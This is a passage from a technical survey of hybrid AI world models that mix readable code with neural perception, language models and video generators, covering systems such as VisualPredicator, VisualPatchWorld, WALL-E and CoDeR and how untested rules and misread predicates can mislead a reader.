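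Agents sometimes write mechanisms for effects that don't exist. In Yang and colleagues' control world, which had ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports for claiming a changed law or giving an unsupported explanation. Noise can also add false structure to an EMPIRIC model. In one Fan run, errors in the measured platform heights created a small lip in the model, and the simulated ball stalled on it until the agent removed the lip.

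Some effects will remain unexplained. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists turbulence, uneven floors, worn joints, heat and falling battery voltage among the things that simulators omit or simplify. An agent could write a rule for the battery if it could measure the charge. Turbulence is harder because differences too small to measure can change the outcome.

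EMPIRIC's programs are deterministic, so the fit handles unexplained errors by widening the ranges of the parameters. If the average squared error is four times what the allowance implies, the ranges become roughly twice as wide. This makes the planner more cautious but can mislead a reader, because a wide range for the wind force may mean that the robot has tried too few gusts, that the fan is erratic, or that the program should include distance. Aljalbout and colleagues describe an earlier hybrid that added a network with random outputs to a deterministic simulator to capture uncertainty about contacts. Such a network can represent chance directly, but people can't read its rule.

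### The engine under the program

The glue program takes a minute to read, but the engine underneath determines what happens when blocks touch, and few readers will inspect that engine. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigated failures in robot benchmarks that run on another engine, PhysX. In one episode, a robot put a can in a basket, and within a single step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. A fixed threshold in the collision code had made PhysX report an overlap of about 2 cm between objects that weren't touching. With a smaller threshold, the same robot controller succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

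Bullet, the engine inside PyBullet, is gentler by default and pushes a can out of a 2 cm overlap at about 1 metre per second. Raising one error-correction setting to 0.8 increases the speed to about 10 metres per second. A reader could not tell from the glue program which setting was in force.

EMPIRIC's simulated tests couldn't expose engine errors of this kind, because the environment and the agent's model both ran on PyBullet and would have shared them. On a real robot, such an error would look like a missing mechanism, and the agent might write a plausible, well-named force that only cancels the error.

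## Neural perception feeding a program: VisualPredicator and VisualPatchWorld

EMPIRIC's agent received object positions as named numbers, and PoE-World got its objects from a detector that its researchers had to patch by hand. A robot with only a camera must extract this information from images. VisualPredicator asks yes-or-no questions of a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. VisualPatchWorld measures where each object is and fits laws of motion to the measurements. Both produce rules that a person can read, but the rules use the perception step's output even when it is wrong.

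### Predicates that question an image

A predicate such as "x is holding y" becomes a fact once it names particular objects, such as this robot and that jug. The facts that are true at one moment form an abstract state, and a planner can search through abstract states much faster than through images. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *VisualPredicator*, describe a robot that learns its own predicates, each a short Python function. Some functions only read sensors, for example to check whether the gripper is open. Others crop the camera image to the relevant objects and ask the vision-language model whether a statement about them is true. Derived predicates use no image and compute their answer from other facts. Here is an invented example of an image predicate and a derived one:

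```python
def under_tap(state, cup, tap):
    if distance(state, cup, tap) > 0.3:      # metres, from object tracking
        return False
    picture = crop(state.image, [cup, tap])
    return ask_model(picture, f"{cup.label} is directly under {tap.label}")

def ready_to_fill(facts, cup, tap):          # derived: no image needed
    return ("under_tap", cup, tap) in facts and ("full", cup) not in facts
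```

The code calls the neural network through `ask_model`, while derived predicates keep logic and arithmetic in readable code. In the Balance task, for example, a machine starts only if two plates hold the same number of blocks, and a derived predicate counts the blocks.

VisualPredicator also helps the network by drawing a number on each object in the image and adding the previous image, the last action and the previous answer to the prompt. If the robot's arm hides a jug's handle, the information that the robot has just picked up the jug makes the right answer much easier to find.

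### Learning which facts matter

The robot starts with ready-made skills, such as picking and placing. For each skill, VisualPredicator learns one or more operators, which state the facts a skill requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. One learned operator for picking up a block requires an open gripper, adds the fact that the robot is holding the block, and removes the fact that the gripper is open. If the required facts hold in the abstract state s, the next state is

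s′ = (s without the removed facts) ∪ (the added facts)

so the operators together form a deterministic transition function over facts.

The operators start almost empty. The agent plans with them anyway, and its failures show what is missing. VisualPredicator then prompts the vision-language model for new predicates by showing it states where a skill worked and states where it failed, by showing it states before and after a successful action, or by asking it for logical combinations of existing predicates. Many of the proposals are useless, so a search adds predicates one at a time, looking for a small set whose operators separate the successes from the failures. In one run of a coffee-making task, the search kept 9 of 46 candidates.

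The operators also require as few facts as possible. An earlier algorithm required every fact that had held each time a skill worked. After practice with a single cup, it could conclude that pouring requires the coffee kettle to be in the machine, so with several cups the robot would keep putting the kettle back. VisualPredicator drops such a requirement unless it helps to explain a failure. This is a form of the optimism that WorldCoder relies on.

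### Five simulated tasks

Liang and colleagues tested the system on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated settings, with more objects than in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five runs.

| Setting | VisualPredicator | Handwritten predicates and operators | No image questions or derived predicates | No new predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 |
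| Blocks | 96 | 94 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Cover Heavy | 97 | 100 | 46 | 36.7 |
| Coffee | 65.3 | 99.3 | 68 | 0 |
| Balance | 100 | 100 | 20 | 25.3 |

Liang and colleagues describe the solve rates as near-perfect, which is fair for four of the settings but not for Coffee. The version without image questions did slightly better there. The vision-language model couldn't tell whether the jug was full, so the researchers had to supply that predicate. In Balance, the ability to count probably explains most of the gain. Cover Heavy is better evidence for image questions, because the robot has to recognise which blocks are too heavy to lift.

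Two baselines had no learned world model of this kind. MAPLE, a reinforcement-learning method, did poorly with a similar amount of experience. ViLa prompts a vision-language model to choose actions directly. It managed simple pick-and-place tasks, but in harder settings it often proposed impossible actions, such as taking a block from the middle of a stack.

### Names instead of functions

pix2pred, which Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, introduced, leaves more of the work to the network. Its image predicates are just names, such as `NoObjectsOnTop(table)`, and the vision-language model judges each name directly against the camera images. The system learns from a few demonstrations photographed from a person's point of view, so the robot doesn't have to practise.

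pix2pred prompts the model for synonyms and opposites as well, so the candidates for a burger task include "cooked", "grilled" and "raw". A search keeps the few that help planning and that the model labels consistently. Since labels are noisy, the simulated experiments accept a fact as a requirement if it held in at least 80% of the relevant examples. The model can also answer "unknown", but pix2pred treats this as "false", so a cup that the robot can't see into becomes a cup without juice.

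Athalye and colleagues tested pix2pred on a Spot robot that cleaned tables and operated a juicer, counting a test as a success if the system produced a correct plan. After six demonstrations of cleaning, pix2pred succeeded in all 15 tests, compared with 11 for a version of ViLa that saw the same demonstrations. After ten demonstrations of juicing, pix2pred succeeded in 10 of 15, compared with 5 for ViLa. They traced all of the robot's failures to misread predicates, so the learned rules were adequate for these tests.

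VisualPredicator and pix2pred assume that the world changes only when the robot acts. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds causal processes, each with a starting condition, an effect, a strength and a random delay. For example, the model can predict that water will boil some time after the robot switches on the burner, so the robot can do something else in the meantime. ExoPredicator solved nearly all test tasks in three simulated settings and over 80% in two others. In the boiling task, it learned that water spills if there is no jug under the tap, but not that water also spills if the jug is full.

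### How perception errors add up

Suppose a plan depends on five predicates, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so nearly one state in four contains a mistake. The number of facts grows quickly with the number of objects. With six blocks, there are 30 possible facts of the form "this block is on that one". At 95% accuracy per fact, all 30 are right only 21% of the time, and at 99% they are right 74% of the time.

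The errors also add up over time. If the robot reads five facts at each of ten steps with 95% accuracy per fact, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 99.8% accuracy per fact. Exact operators don't help, because they carry wrong facts forward along with right ones. Checking the facts again after each action can reveal a mistake, but it also creates false alarms. With five checks at 95% accuracy, about 23% of successful actions would seem to have failed.

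Errors in the same image are unlikely to be independent, since poor light or a badly placed arm can affect several answers at once. For five predicates at 95% accuracy, the chance of a fully correct state is 75% if no two errors occur together and 95% if they always do. Shared errors therefore make a single state more reliable than it would be if errors were independent. But if the same cause persists, asking the model again won't help. Including earlier answers in the prompt can make this worse. Athalye and colleagues added a second check during training because the model sometimes based its reasoning on a wrong value from the step before.

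*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these problems affect a planner. In one approach, a vision-language model answers questions about facts and an ordinary planner chooses the actions. In the other, the vision-language model chooses the actions itself. In a world of coloured blocks, where the whole scene is visible, the first approach solved 46% of tasks and the second 9%. In a simulated household, the first solved 5% and the second 34%. Merler and colleagues attribute the reversal to perception errors that compound when the robot sees only part of the scene, and to household knowledge that lets a vision-language model guess sensible actions.

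The figures are averages over five open-weight models, and newer models probably misread fewer images. The calculation also counts every error, but only errors in facts the plan uses affect a planner. Even so, one wrong answer can make a planner classify a possible task as impossible, because it applies strict rules that a model choosing actions directly does not.

### From an image to a law of motion

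Yes-or-no facts are enough to decide whether to pick up a jug, but pushing a block to an exact position requires coordinates and a law of motion. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) first turns each image into a scene graph, a text list of the objects, their positions and orientations, and relations such as which objects are near each other.

In a task with a T-shaped block, a vision-language model usually identified the objects and their relations correctly, but its coordinates were off by 236 pixels, compared with 1.8 pixels for colour-based image processing. VisualPatchWorld therefore uses conventional image processing in three of its four tasks. For the fourth, which involves a cube in three dimensions, it uses a small neural network trained on 50 separate episodes, presumably with the true positions as labels.

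A code model then receives a description of the variables and 16 recorded transitions, and writes six programs in a single reply. The prompt requires programs that differ in the kind of law they contain and not just in their numbers. Each has up to 12 named constants, which an optimiser fits by minimising

Σ ((predicted value − recorded value) ÷ typical one-step change)²

over short rollouts. The division stops quantities with large numbers from dominating the sum. VisualPatchWorld then runs each fitted program for five steps at a time on episodes it hasn't used for fitting, and keeps the program with the lowest error. HDTwinGen also leaves the form of an equation to a language model and the numbers to an optimiser, but VisualPatchWorld starts with several rival laws.

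### A fingertip is not a free point

One task uses a flat robot arm with two links, each 0.12 metres long. The recorded state contains the shoulder angle θ₁, the elbow angle θ₂ and the position of the fingertip. The angles determine the position:

x = 0.12 cos θ₁ + 0.12 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = 0.12 sin θ₁ + 0.12 sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Bai and Xiong ran six earlier methods on this task, including WorldCoder, PoE-World and POMDP Coder, each with three language models. Seventeen of the resulting programs loaded, and none of them used a sine or cosine. They moved the fingertip as if it were a free point, adding an amount to its x and y coordinates for each action.

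A free-point law can look accurate over one step and still be far off after many. Suppose the arm lies straight along the x axis, with its fingertip at (0.24, 0), and each action turns the shoulder by 0.05 radians. The first action raises the fingertip by about 12 mm. A law that adds 12 mm to y at each step is wrong by only 0.3 mm after that action. After 20 actions, the true fingertip is at about (0.13, 0.20), but the law puts it at (0.24, 0.24), about 12 cm away and beyond the arm's reach.

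Better constants can't fix this, because the same turn moves the fingertip upwards in one pose and sideways in another. When the optimiser fitted a free-point law to many poses, it shrank the effect of the action almost to zero, so the predicted fingertip hardly moved. Even a planner that looks only one step ahead can't use such a model, because every action seems equally good.

With the language model Qwen3.5, every run of VisualPatchWorld selected the correct law and estimated link lengths to within 3% of the true value. In the main comparison, the planner succeeded 83.6% of the time, against 49.6% for the best earlier method and 16.4% for a program that predicts no change. Qwen3-Coder never proposed the correct law, so there was no good candidate to fit or select, and the success rate stayed at 16.4%. Bai and Xiong then added to its prompt 24 general mechanisms that Qwen3-Coder had written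 before seeing any of the tasks. One described a chain of rotating links, and the success rate rose to 84.4%.

A program can have the right equations and still lack an important detail. Two runs selected the same equations with nearly the same constants, but only one program stopped the elbow at 2.77 radians, close to the real limit. Removing that stop lowered that program's success rate to 82.8% but barely changed its prediction error, because the recorded arm rarely bent that far. The Block demonstrations left Pinductor with a similar gap at the edge of the row.

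### Results with and without images

Bai and Xiong's full system adds a revision stage that searches the recordings for physical limits and object shapes, and lets the language model write and test code for contact between objects. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. LeWM is a neural world model that learns from pixels without written laws.

| Model | Navigation | Robot arm | Cube | T-shaped block | Average |
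|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPatchWorld, simulator state | 94.5 | 98.9 | 81.5 | 92.3 | 91.8 |
| VisualPatchWorld, images only | 94.8 | 100 | 80.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 |
| LeWM, images only | 87 | 86 | 74 | 96 | 85.8 |
| Best earlier code method on each task, simulator state | 96.0 | 49.6 | 80.8 | 23.2 | 62.4 |
| Program that predicts no change | 5.2 | 16.4 | 69.2 | 0 | 22.7 |
| True simulator | 100 | 100 | 88 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

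The lead of 1.8 points over LeWM is too small to show that VisualPatchWorld is better. The 87.6% comes from a single learned program for each task, LeWM's scores come from its own paper with a different planner, and LeWM scored much higher on the T-shaped block. The Cube column is also less informative, because the planner's first guess already moves toward the goal and succeeds 69.2% of the time without a useful model. The result still shows that readable laws can compete with a neural model when both start from images.

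The comparison with earlier code methods somewhat favours VisualPatchWorld, because those methods received fewer episodes, had no separate step for fitting constants, and ran without their original means of exploration. Results also depended on the language model. Given simulator state, the revised system averaged 91.2% in one run with Qwen3.5, but 81.5% with gpt-oss-120b and 76.9% with Qwen3-Coder. Only Qwen3.5 wrote contact code that passed all nine physics tests. Bai and Xiong had added two of these tests after studying failures on the T-shaped block, though the tests used other shapes.

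Correcting the image processing alone raised the revised robot arm program's success rate from 54.8% to 100%. A two-link arm can usually reach the same point with its elbow bent either way, and an early version of the image processing chose the wrong bend in 76.9% of frames.

Before the revision stage, Bai and Xiong also tested the effects of these faulty images on learning and planning separately. A program fitted to faulty images succeeded 84.4% of the time when it planned from the true state, compared with only 58.0% for a program fitted to the true state that planned from faulty images. Learning can draw on many frames, but a planner has to act on the current one. Ordinary random noise harmed learning much less than the faulty images did. Even when the noise was as large as a typical one-step change, refitting selected the correct law for the arm.

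### What a predicate's name tells the reader

For Cover Heavy, Liang and colleagues first planned to use wooden blocks and heavy metal ones. The vision-language model proposed sensible predicates, `IsWood` and `IsMetal`, but couldn't judge them reliably. The researchers then tried black and white blocks, and finally green and red ones, which solved the problem. One of the published rules allows the robot to pick up a block only if `IsBlack` is true. The predicate's name accurately describes what it checks, but the rule uses colour as a stand-in for weight, which appears nowhere in the code. A robot using this rule would try to lift a heavy black block but wouldn't try to lift a light white one.

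The usual way to repair an image predicate is to reword its question, and VisualPredicator does this by proposing variations in later rounds. For the juicer, no wording enabled pix2pred's model to tell whether a cup was under the right valve, so Athalye and colleagues marked the areas on the table. Changing the scene in this way is harder in somebody's kitchen.

Some of pix2pred's learned predicates are hard to interpret. One called `clear5` seems to mean that the robot's hand is empty. The juicer model requires a cup to satisfy `IsPlastic` before the robot may put it under the waste valve, but not under the juice valve. This difference is probably an accident of the ten demonstrations.

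The search favors answers that are consistent and useful for planning, but it doesn't check whether they match the predicate's meaning. Suppose a network answers "Is the jug full?" by checking whether the jug is in the coffee machine. If nearly every jug in the machine was full during training, the predicate will pass the search but give the wrong answer once the robot carries a full jug away. A related problem is concept leakage, where a named output carries information its name doesn't mention.

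The network might not use the image. VisualPredicator's prompt includes a statement that the robot has just successfully picked up a block, and the network may then have to judge whether the robot is holding it. It could answer correctly from the text alone, and still give that answer after the block has slipped. Replacing the image with a blank one would help show whether the network uses it.

The named constants in VisualPatchWorld can mislead too, but they sometimes make errors easier to notice. In early experiments with the T-shaped block, the programs contained a wrong law for the pusher, and the fitted constants compensated for it. Friction fell from 0.9 to −0.13 and the block's mass shrank to 0.0003, yet the programs succeeded 80% of the time on average. Supplying the correct pusher law lowered success to 52%, because the error that the other constants had offset was gone. A reader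 can tell from a negative friction coefficient that something is wrong, whereas a predicate that returns "true" for the wrong reason looks the same as one that works.

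## Language and video models called from a coded world

VisualPredicator calls a neural network to identify what an image shows. A program can also call a model to generate something new, such as the result of an action, the history of a planet or a video of a sword fight. According to Li and colleagues, coded world models are exactly reproducible because the language model writes the code but plays no part in running it. The systems below still call a model while the code runs, so how much a reader can predict depends on what the program does with the model's output.

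### Calls that decorate and calls that decide

```python
planet.description = ask_model(planet)     # decorates
reactions[a, b] = ask_model(a, b)          # decides
```

If none of the program's rules read `planet.description`, a different reply to that call would change the description but nothing else in later states, given the same actions. The engine does read `reactions`, so a different reply there changes what happens whenever a and b meet. To tell whether a call's result affects what happens later, a reader has to search the rest of the program for code that uses it.

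*AgentGarten* (2026) is a clear case of decoration. Its transition function takes no generated image as input, so drawing errors can't build up in the state, and the system can redraw recorded events in another style. The images can still affect events indirectly by influencing whoever sees them. For example, an agent may decide not to cross a badly drawn bridge.

### WALL-E: rules that overrule a language model

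In *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the slow baseline from CASSANDRA's experiments, a language model predicts whether an action will succeed and what the next state will be. Learned Python rules then check the action and can override the prediction.

Suppose a Minecraft agent plans to mine a diamond with a stone pickaxe, which is too weak. The table shows the values that pass between the code and the model if the model's first prediction is wrong.

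| Value | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory, surroundings and planned action | Program | Language model |
| "Success" and a description of the next state | Language model | Program |
| Names of the tool and the ore | Rule | Language model |
| "False" | Language model | Rule |
| "Failure", a reason and a suggestion | Rule | Planner (a language model) |

The planner then tries an iron pickaxe. The predicted states last only through planning, because the game supplies the real state once the agent acts. WALL-E keeps the rules, however, which are also generated and affect every later prediction.

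To learn these rules, WALL-E prompts a language model to explain recorded successes and failures in words and then to translate the explanations into code. It discards any rule that mispredicts a recorded transition, then picks a small set of the remaining rules that corrects as many of the language model's mistakes as possible.

The third and fourth rows of the table are surprising because a rule meant to correct the language model calls a language model itself. Two of the six printed Minecraft rules do this. The pickaxe rule prompts GPT-4 to say whether the tool suits the ore, answering only "True" or "False". The rule ensures that this check runs every time, but the code doesn't list the suitable tools. The format check is also fragile, because the rule predicts failure only if the reply is exactly `False`. A reply of `False.`, with a full stop, would count as approval.

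All the printed rules describe when an action fails, and Zhou and colleagues apply them only when they predict failure, so the rules can overturn a predicted success but not a predicted failure. Under one printed rule, gathering fails whenever the sky isn't fully bright, which wrongly suggests that darkness itself prevents gathering. Gathering at night often fails because hostile creatures interfere, but it sometimes works, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent such chance outcomes.

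The rules still helped a lot. Without rules or a world model, the agent completed 37% of the Minecraft test tasks. Using a language model as the world model raised this to only 38%, but adding the rules to that model raised it to 69%. With the rules and no world model, the agent completed 61%, so most of the benefit came from the rules.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reduced the prediction to success or failure and added a knowledge graph, which records what each action requires, and a scene graph, which records where the agent has seen each object. As printed, the scene-graph formula only adds facts, so if an agent moved a mug, the graph would list it in both places unless another step removed the old entry.

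The system was tested in Mars, a version of Crafter with altered rules, where cows may shoot arrows. After learning, the rules corrected 92.3% of the transitions that the language model had mispredicted, and the average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. The 92.3% doesn't account for correct predictions that a rule might make wrong. When terrain, survival and crafting rules all changed at once, the reward was only 1.3, compared with 9.5 in the unaltered game. Rules that consult a language model are also risky in altered worlds like these. A query about which pickaxe works in Minecraft would return the ordinary game's answer, even if the altered world had a different one.

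### Web World Models: a planet, a reaction and a card

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, reverse the order. Ordinary web code first computes the next state, and a language model then writes text to go with it:

code state′ = f(code state, action)

text′ ~ model(code state′)

In Galaxy Travel Atlas, a user clicks on a planet in an invented galaxy. The code has already fixed the planet's position, physical type and level of risk, and it sends these to a language model. The model returns short descriptions of the terrain, sky, signals and hazards, and an idea for a mission. The program saves the reply in a file so it can show the same text on the next visit. The text is decorative and doesn't change the map or the routes between planets.

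AI Alchemy, from the same paper, is a sandbox in which grains of different materials fall and collide. When ash first meets water, the engine looks for a stored reaction. If it finds none, it sends the two materials to a language model, which returns a product, such as nutrient mud, and numbers that describe how it behaves. The engine limits the numbers, stores the reaction and applies it from then on. In one demonstration, nutrient mud helped living material grow.

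A reader can look up the reactions that have already happened but can't predict the rest. Twenty materials make 210 possible pairs, counting each material with itself, and every new material adds more.

In a third application, the card game AI Spire, a single reply contains both kinds of output. After a fight, the player can request a card in ordinary words, such as a fireball that also freezes the enemy. The language model returns a name, a description and some effect codes. The game engine carries out the codes, and the description has no effect on play. If the description listed 7 damage and the codes dealt 70, both fields could be valid, and the player would see the mistake only after playing the card.

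All these worlds can keep running when the language model is unavailable, which Feng and colleagues count as a strength. Galaxy Travel falls back on prewritten descriptions of the same planets, but AI Spire hands out stored cards, so the player ends up with a different deck and different fights.

The paper presents seven applications through descriptions and screenshots, which show that people can build such worlds. It doesn't measure how reliable the worlds are, including how often replies break the required format, whether places stay the same, or whether the generated rules make sense.

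### What fields, caches and seeds guarantee

Feng and colleagues make the language model fill in typed fields, which are named slots that accept only a certain kind of value. A list of such fields is called a schema. Their example for a planet, in the programming language TypeScript, is:

```typescript
interface Planet { biome: string; hazard: string; }
```

If the program rejects replies that don't fit the expected format, later code can rely on finding a text field called `hazard`, but not on its content being correct. The program would accept "none" even for a planet that the code has marked as dangerous. Narrower types help. AI Spire accepts only three types of card and whole-number energy costs, though a valid cost can still be far too low.

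A schema also does not give a field one consistent meaning. A weight of 5 might mean kilograms in one reply and pounds in the next. Feng and colleagues' checks can exclude only errors of form, though they describe a path towards "hallucination-free" worlds. In their travel atlas of the real Earth, code selects some allowed themes for each place and the language model picks one. They report that a point near Nairobi "correctly" received a theme called desert-bloom, although Nairobi is a green highland city.

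A cache stores a model's reply under a key and returns the same reply, mistakes included, whenever that key comes up again. The choice of key matters. If the key is only a planet's location, the text will still describe a bridge as standing after the code has recorded its collapse. If the key also includes the state of the bridge, the collapse triggers a new call to the model, and the new text may give the local innkeeper a different name.

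A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Feng and colleagues calculate one from each location. Ordinary code draws the star map, so the same seed reliably gives the same map. They argue that the seed also makes the language model return the same text, so that places stay the same "with no storage cost". They don't test this, and it holds only if the prompt, the model and the software that runs it all stay the same. Six and colleagues found that a fixed seed wasn't enough to make replies repeatable. Galaxy Travel's file cache is safer, but it needs storage.

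### Code World Model: a rough animation becomes a video

*Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) surveys a newer family of systems in which code keeps the state and a video model draws it. One of them, *Code World Model*, shares its name with the general idea. Suppose a player swings a sword at a guard. The code checks that the guard is within the sword's reach, records a hit and lowers the guard's health. It then draws a proxy video, a rough animation at a quarter of the final width and height that shows where everything is and how the camera moves. The video model uses the proxy video and a text prompt about appearance and action to generate the detailed video the player sees.

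*Code World Model* splits the state into an executable part and a visual part:

executable state′ = T(executable state, action)

visual state′ ~ G(visual state, executable state′)

The first equation doesn't contain the visual state, so the guard loses health even if the sword misses in the video. The generated frames still affect later frames, because the video model receives the last 34 frames of each five-second clip when it continues the scene.

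The paper also describes a fuller loop in which generated images inform the coding agent's later decisions. In the prototype, which lacks this loop, a user plays through the rough world and the video model then renders the recording.

Another call in the same design does decide what happens in the world. If a player assassinates a city's ruler, the coding agent is supposed to work out the consequences and write them into the program, for instance as new rules for patrols and for choosing a successor. These rules govern the city from then on. Anyone can read them afterwards, but someone who read the code before the assassination could not have foreseen them.

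*Code World Model* presents example clips and side-by-side comparisons with other systems but no measurements, so it gives no figure for how often the video contradicts the proxy. In these examples, the video model follows the proxies closely after training on 5.6 hours of gameplay from Grand Theft Auto V. The coding agent started from existing game code instead of building complex worlds from scratch. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) describes a similar division in which an engine evaluates every rule and a video model draws the frames in real time.

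### CoDeR: colours that return to the world

*Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (Fang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDeR, a system that sends generated images back into the coded world. A language model plans the world's rules, and several coding agents, running on GPT-6 Astra, write the world as a plain 3D scene with working parts. A video model generates images of the scene, and a step called registration stores parts of those images on the scene's surfaces.

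Suppose a user opens a door. The program applies its rule for doors, swings this one open and reveals the room behind it. The following values then cross the boundary:

| Value | Direction | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain view of the scene, with earlier colours where available | Program to video model | Guides the new video |
| Distance from the camera to each visible point | Program to video model | Guides the new video |
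| Text about the place and its objects | Program to video model | Guides the new video |
| Finished video | Video model to user | May influence the user's next action |
| Colours of some pixels | Video model to program | Stay on the surfaces for later views |

Because the program knows the position of the camera and the shape of the scene, it can work out which surface each pixel shows. For the next view, it projects the stored colours onto the surfaces that are visible from there. At each pixel, the new input to the video model is

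R = M × (stored colour) + (1 − M) × (plain colour)

where M is 1 if a stored colour is available and 0 otherwise. The video model learns to complete such half-painted views. A wall that it painted red should therefore still be red when the user turns round again.

Fang and colleagues describe registration in CoDeR as making observations part of the world, but it records only colour, and they describe no rule that uses that colour. If the video model paints a window on a solid wall, registration can preserve the window for every later visitor, but the wall is still solid in the program and nobody can climb through. The window could change later events only if somebody saw it and acted on it, for example by spending time trying to open it.

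Stored colours can also go out of date. The video model produces ordinary images, which mix an object's own colour with the light on it, so a bright patch under a lamp may be stored as part of the object's colour. If the program later switches off the lamp, the prompt can describe a dark room while the stored colours show a bright one, and the formula doesn't resolve the conflict. Fang and colleagues suggest generating material and lighting separately in future versions.

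On WorldScore, a benchmark with ten measures of generated video, CoDeR averaged 87.9, compared with 74.8 for the best of three other systems. More than two fifths of this lead came from a measure of how much motion the video contains. Without registration, the score for keeping the subject consistent fell from 96.3 to 84.6, which is good evidence that the stored colours help. None of these scores measures how often the video disagrees with the program's state.

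The evidence for memory, interaction and events out of view consists of examples. In one, the camera turns away from a cup under a running tap, and when the camera turns back, the water has risen. Code explains this well, since the program can keep filling the cup while it is out of view. In another, one agent knocks down a target and a second agent sees it fall. Fang and colleagues credit registration for this, but a shared program that records the fallen target would be enough. They also collected 30 questionnaires, in which people preferred CoDeR to four other systems.

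Image quality declined noticeably after about 5,000 frames, or roughly 40 clips, as errors passed from one clip to the next. Since the rules don't use the images as input, this decline doesn't have to affect the events in the program.

### When a generated image changes the state

*State World Models* (2026) describes a system in which generated images can change later events. Code first applies the player's action and produces a provisional state. A video model then draws the result, and a vision-language model analyzes the clip and proposes updates to the state. The program checks these proposals against fixed rules and uses the accepted ones when it resolves the next action.

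Suppose a player throws a vase and the code doesn't specify where it lands. The video shows it landing on a sofa, and the vision-language model detects this. The rules allow vases on sofas, so the vase stays there for the rest of the game. This lets the video model supply details missing from the code, but it also means the video helps determine the game's state instead of only displaying it. Checking against the rules can catch a vase inside a wall, but not a vase that should have landed on the floor or a cushion that the vision-language model mistook for the vase.

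A reader needs the clip and the proposed update as well as the code to find out why the vase is on the sofa. Rerunning the program with the same actions may put the vase somewhere else, so a saved game has to include whatever the models contributed. *WorldRuler* (2026), which also combines written rules with generated video, saves the rules, the state, the progress of each rule, and the links between objects in the rules and objects on the screen together. The links are needed because a restored rule about a gate is of little use if the system can't identify the gate in the picture.

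## How a hybrid model can mislead its reader, and what checks exist

A reader can check every line of a hybrid model without finding an error and still expect the wrong behaviour from it. The code may lack a rule that the test data never triggered. A named value may carry information that its name doesn't indicate, or the name may be attached to the wrong thing even though every answer is correct. The evidence on missing rules comes from code world models, while the evidence on names comes mostly from image classifiers, whose networks do the same job as those that answer VisualPredicator's questions.

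### The wall that no test run reached

The program below moves a cart along a track. It simplifies an experiment from Aguilar Martín's *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026).

```python
def step(x, v, push):
    v = v + (3 * push - 0.3 * v) * 0.1
    x = x + v * 0.1
    if x >= 8:          # a wall
        x, v = 8, 0
    return x, v
```

Without the two lines about the wall, the program still predicts every movement exactly until the cart gets there. Aguilar Martín calls such a special regime a mode. The usual acceptance test compares the program with recordings of random behaviour. If a single rollout meets the mode with probability r, the probability that N independent rollouts all miss it is exactly

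(1 − r)ᴺ

If a mode occurs in one rollout in 1,000 on average, a sample of 1,000 rollouts has about a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 rollouts. The calculation counts whole rollouts because the steps within one rollout aren't independent.

In the experiment, about 1.1% of random rollouts hit the wall, so a test with 40 rollouts should miss it 63% of the time. GPT-5.4 and a smaller version received 40 rollouts and a description that left out the wall. The cart never reached the wall in 20 of 40 separate sets of rollouts, and all 20 programs written from those sets passed the test.

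These programs led to very poor planning. The track had a small reward on the left and a larger one beyond the wall, so the planner drove right and pushed against the wall for the whole episode. It earned 0.02 on average with a handwritten program that lacked the wall, compared with 17.77 with the true rules. Even a better language model could not have inferred the wall from the rollouts, which look the same whether or not the wall exists. It would have needed a hint from another source, such as the description.

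A stricter tolerance doesn't help either. Aguilar Martín also tested a program that used twice the correct drag and so was slightly wrong almost everywhere. The test rejected this program in all 300 trials, although the planner earned exactly as much with it as with the true rules. The program without the wall passed about two thirds of its trials.

Code can easily hide this kind of error because it can be exact on one side of a boundary and completely wrong on the other. If neither the true world nor the model can change abruptly, a large error at one point comes with smaller errors nearby, where a test is more likely to find them. This doesn't hold at walls, latches and hard stops, where behavior changes abruptly.

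When the rollouts did include the mode, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version wrote the rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and on a pendulum with a hard stop. They never wrote it exactly in 156 attempts on a sticky patch on a flat surface. Most often they replaced the patch with a straight edge. In the main patch experiment, the test rejected all 76 programs whose rollouts had touched a patch.

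### New test data, and a planner that goes elsewhere

Many pipelines test a program on the same rollouts they used to repair it. Aguilar Martín took 650 programs that scored perfectly on their own data and tested them on new rollouts. Forty failed, 39 of them only where a rollout reached a mode. New rollouts help, but they can also miss a mode. For the cart, adding 40 new rollouts to the original 40 lowers the predicted chance that none reaches the wall from 63% to 40%.

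Four of the pendulum programs instead contained the real stop and a second, invented one on the other side. Three passed the new test because no rollout reached the invented stop. A check over a grid of states exposed all four, and a reader who knew that the pendulum had only one stop could also spot the fault. Invented rules are easier to catch by reading than missing ones because they appear in the code.

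Random tests also rarely reach some of the states a planner visits in its search for reward, as Aguilar Martín had already found in games. On the cart, only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell in the region where the random test could guarantee the accuracy of smoothly varying models.

One remedy is for the planner to mark the position where a prediction failed and cut off imagined routes that cross it. A single contact was enough at every tested position of the wall and of the pendulum's stop. The remedy worked less well around the sticky patches, and it failed in 7 of 20 episodes in the hardest setting.

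### What the probability of a "four" gives away

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes classifiers with a readable middle layer. One network turns an image x into named concepts, such as "bone spurs", and a second function turns the concepts into an answer:

answer = f(g(x))

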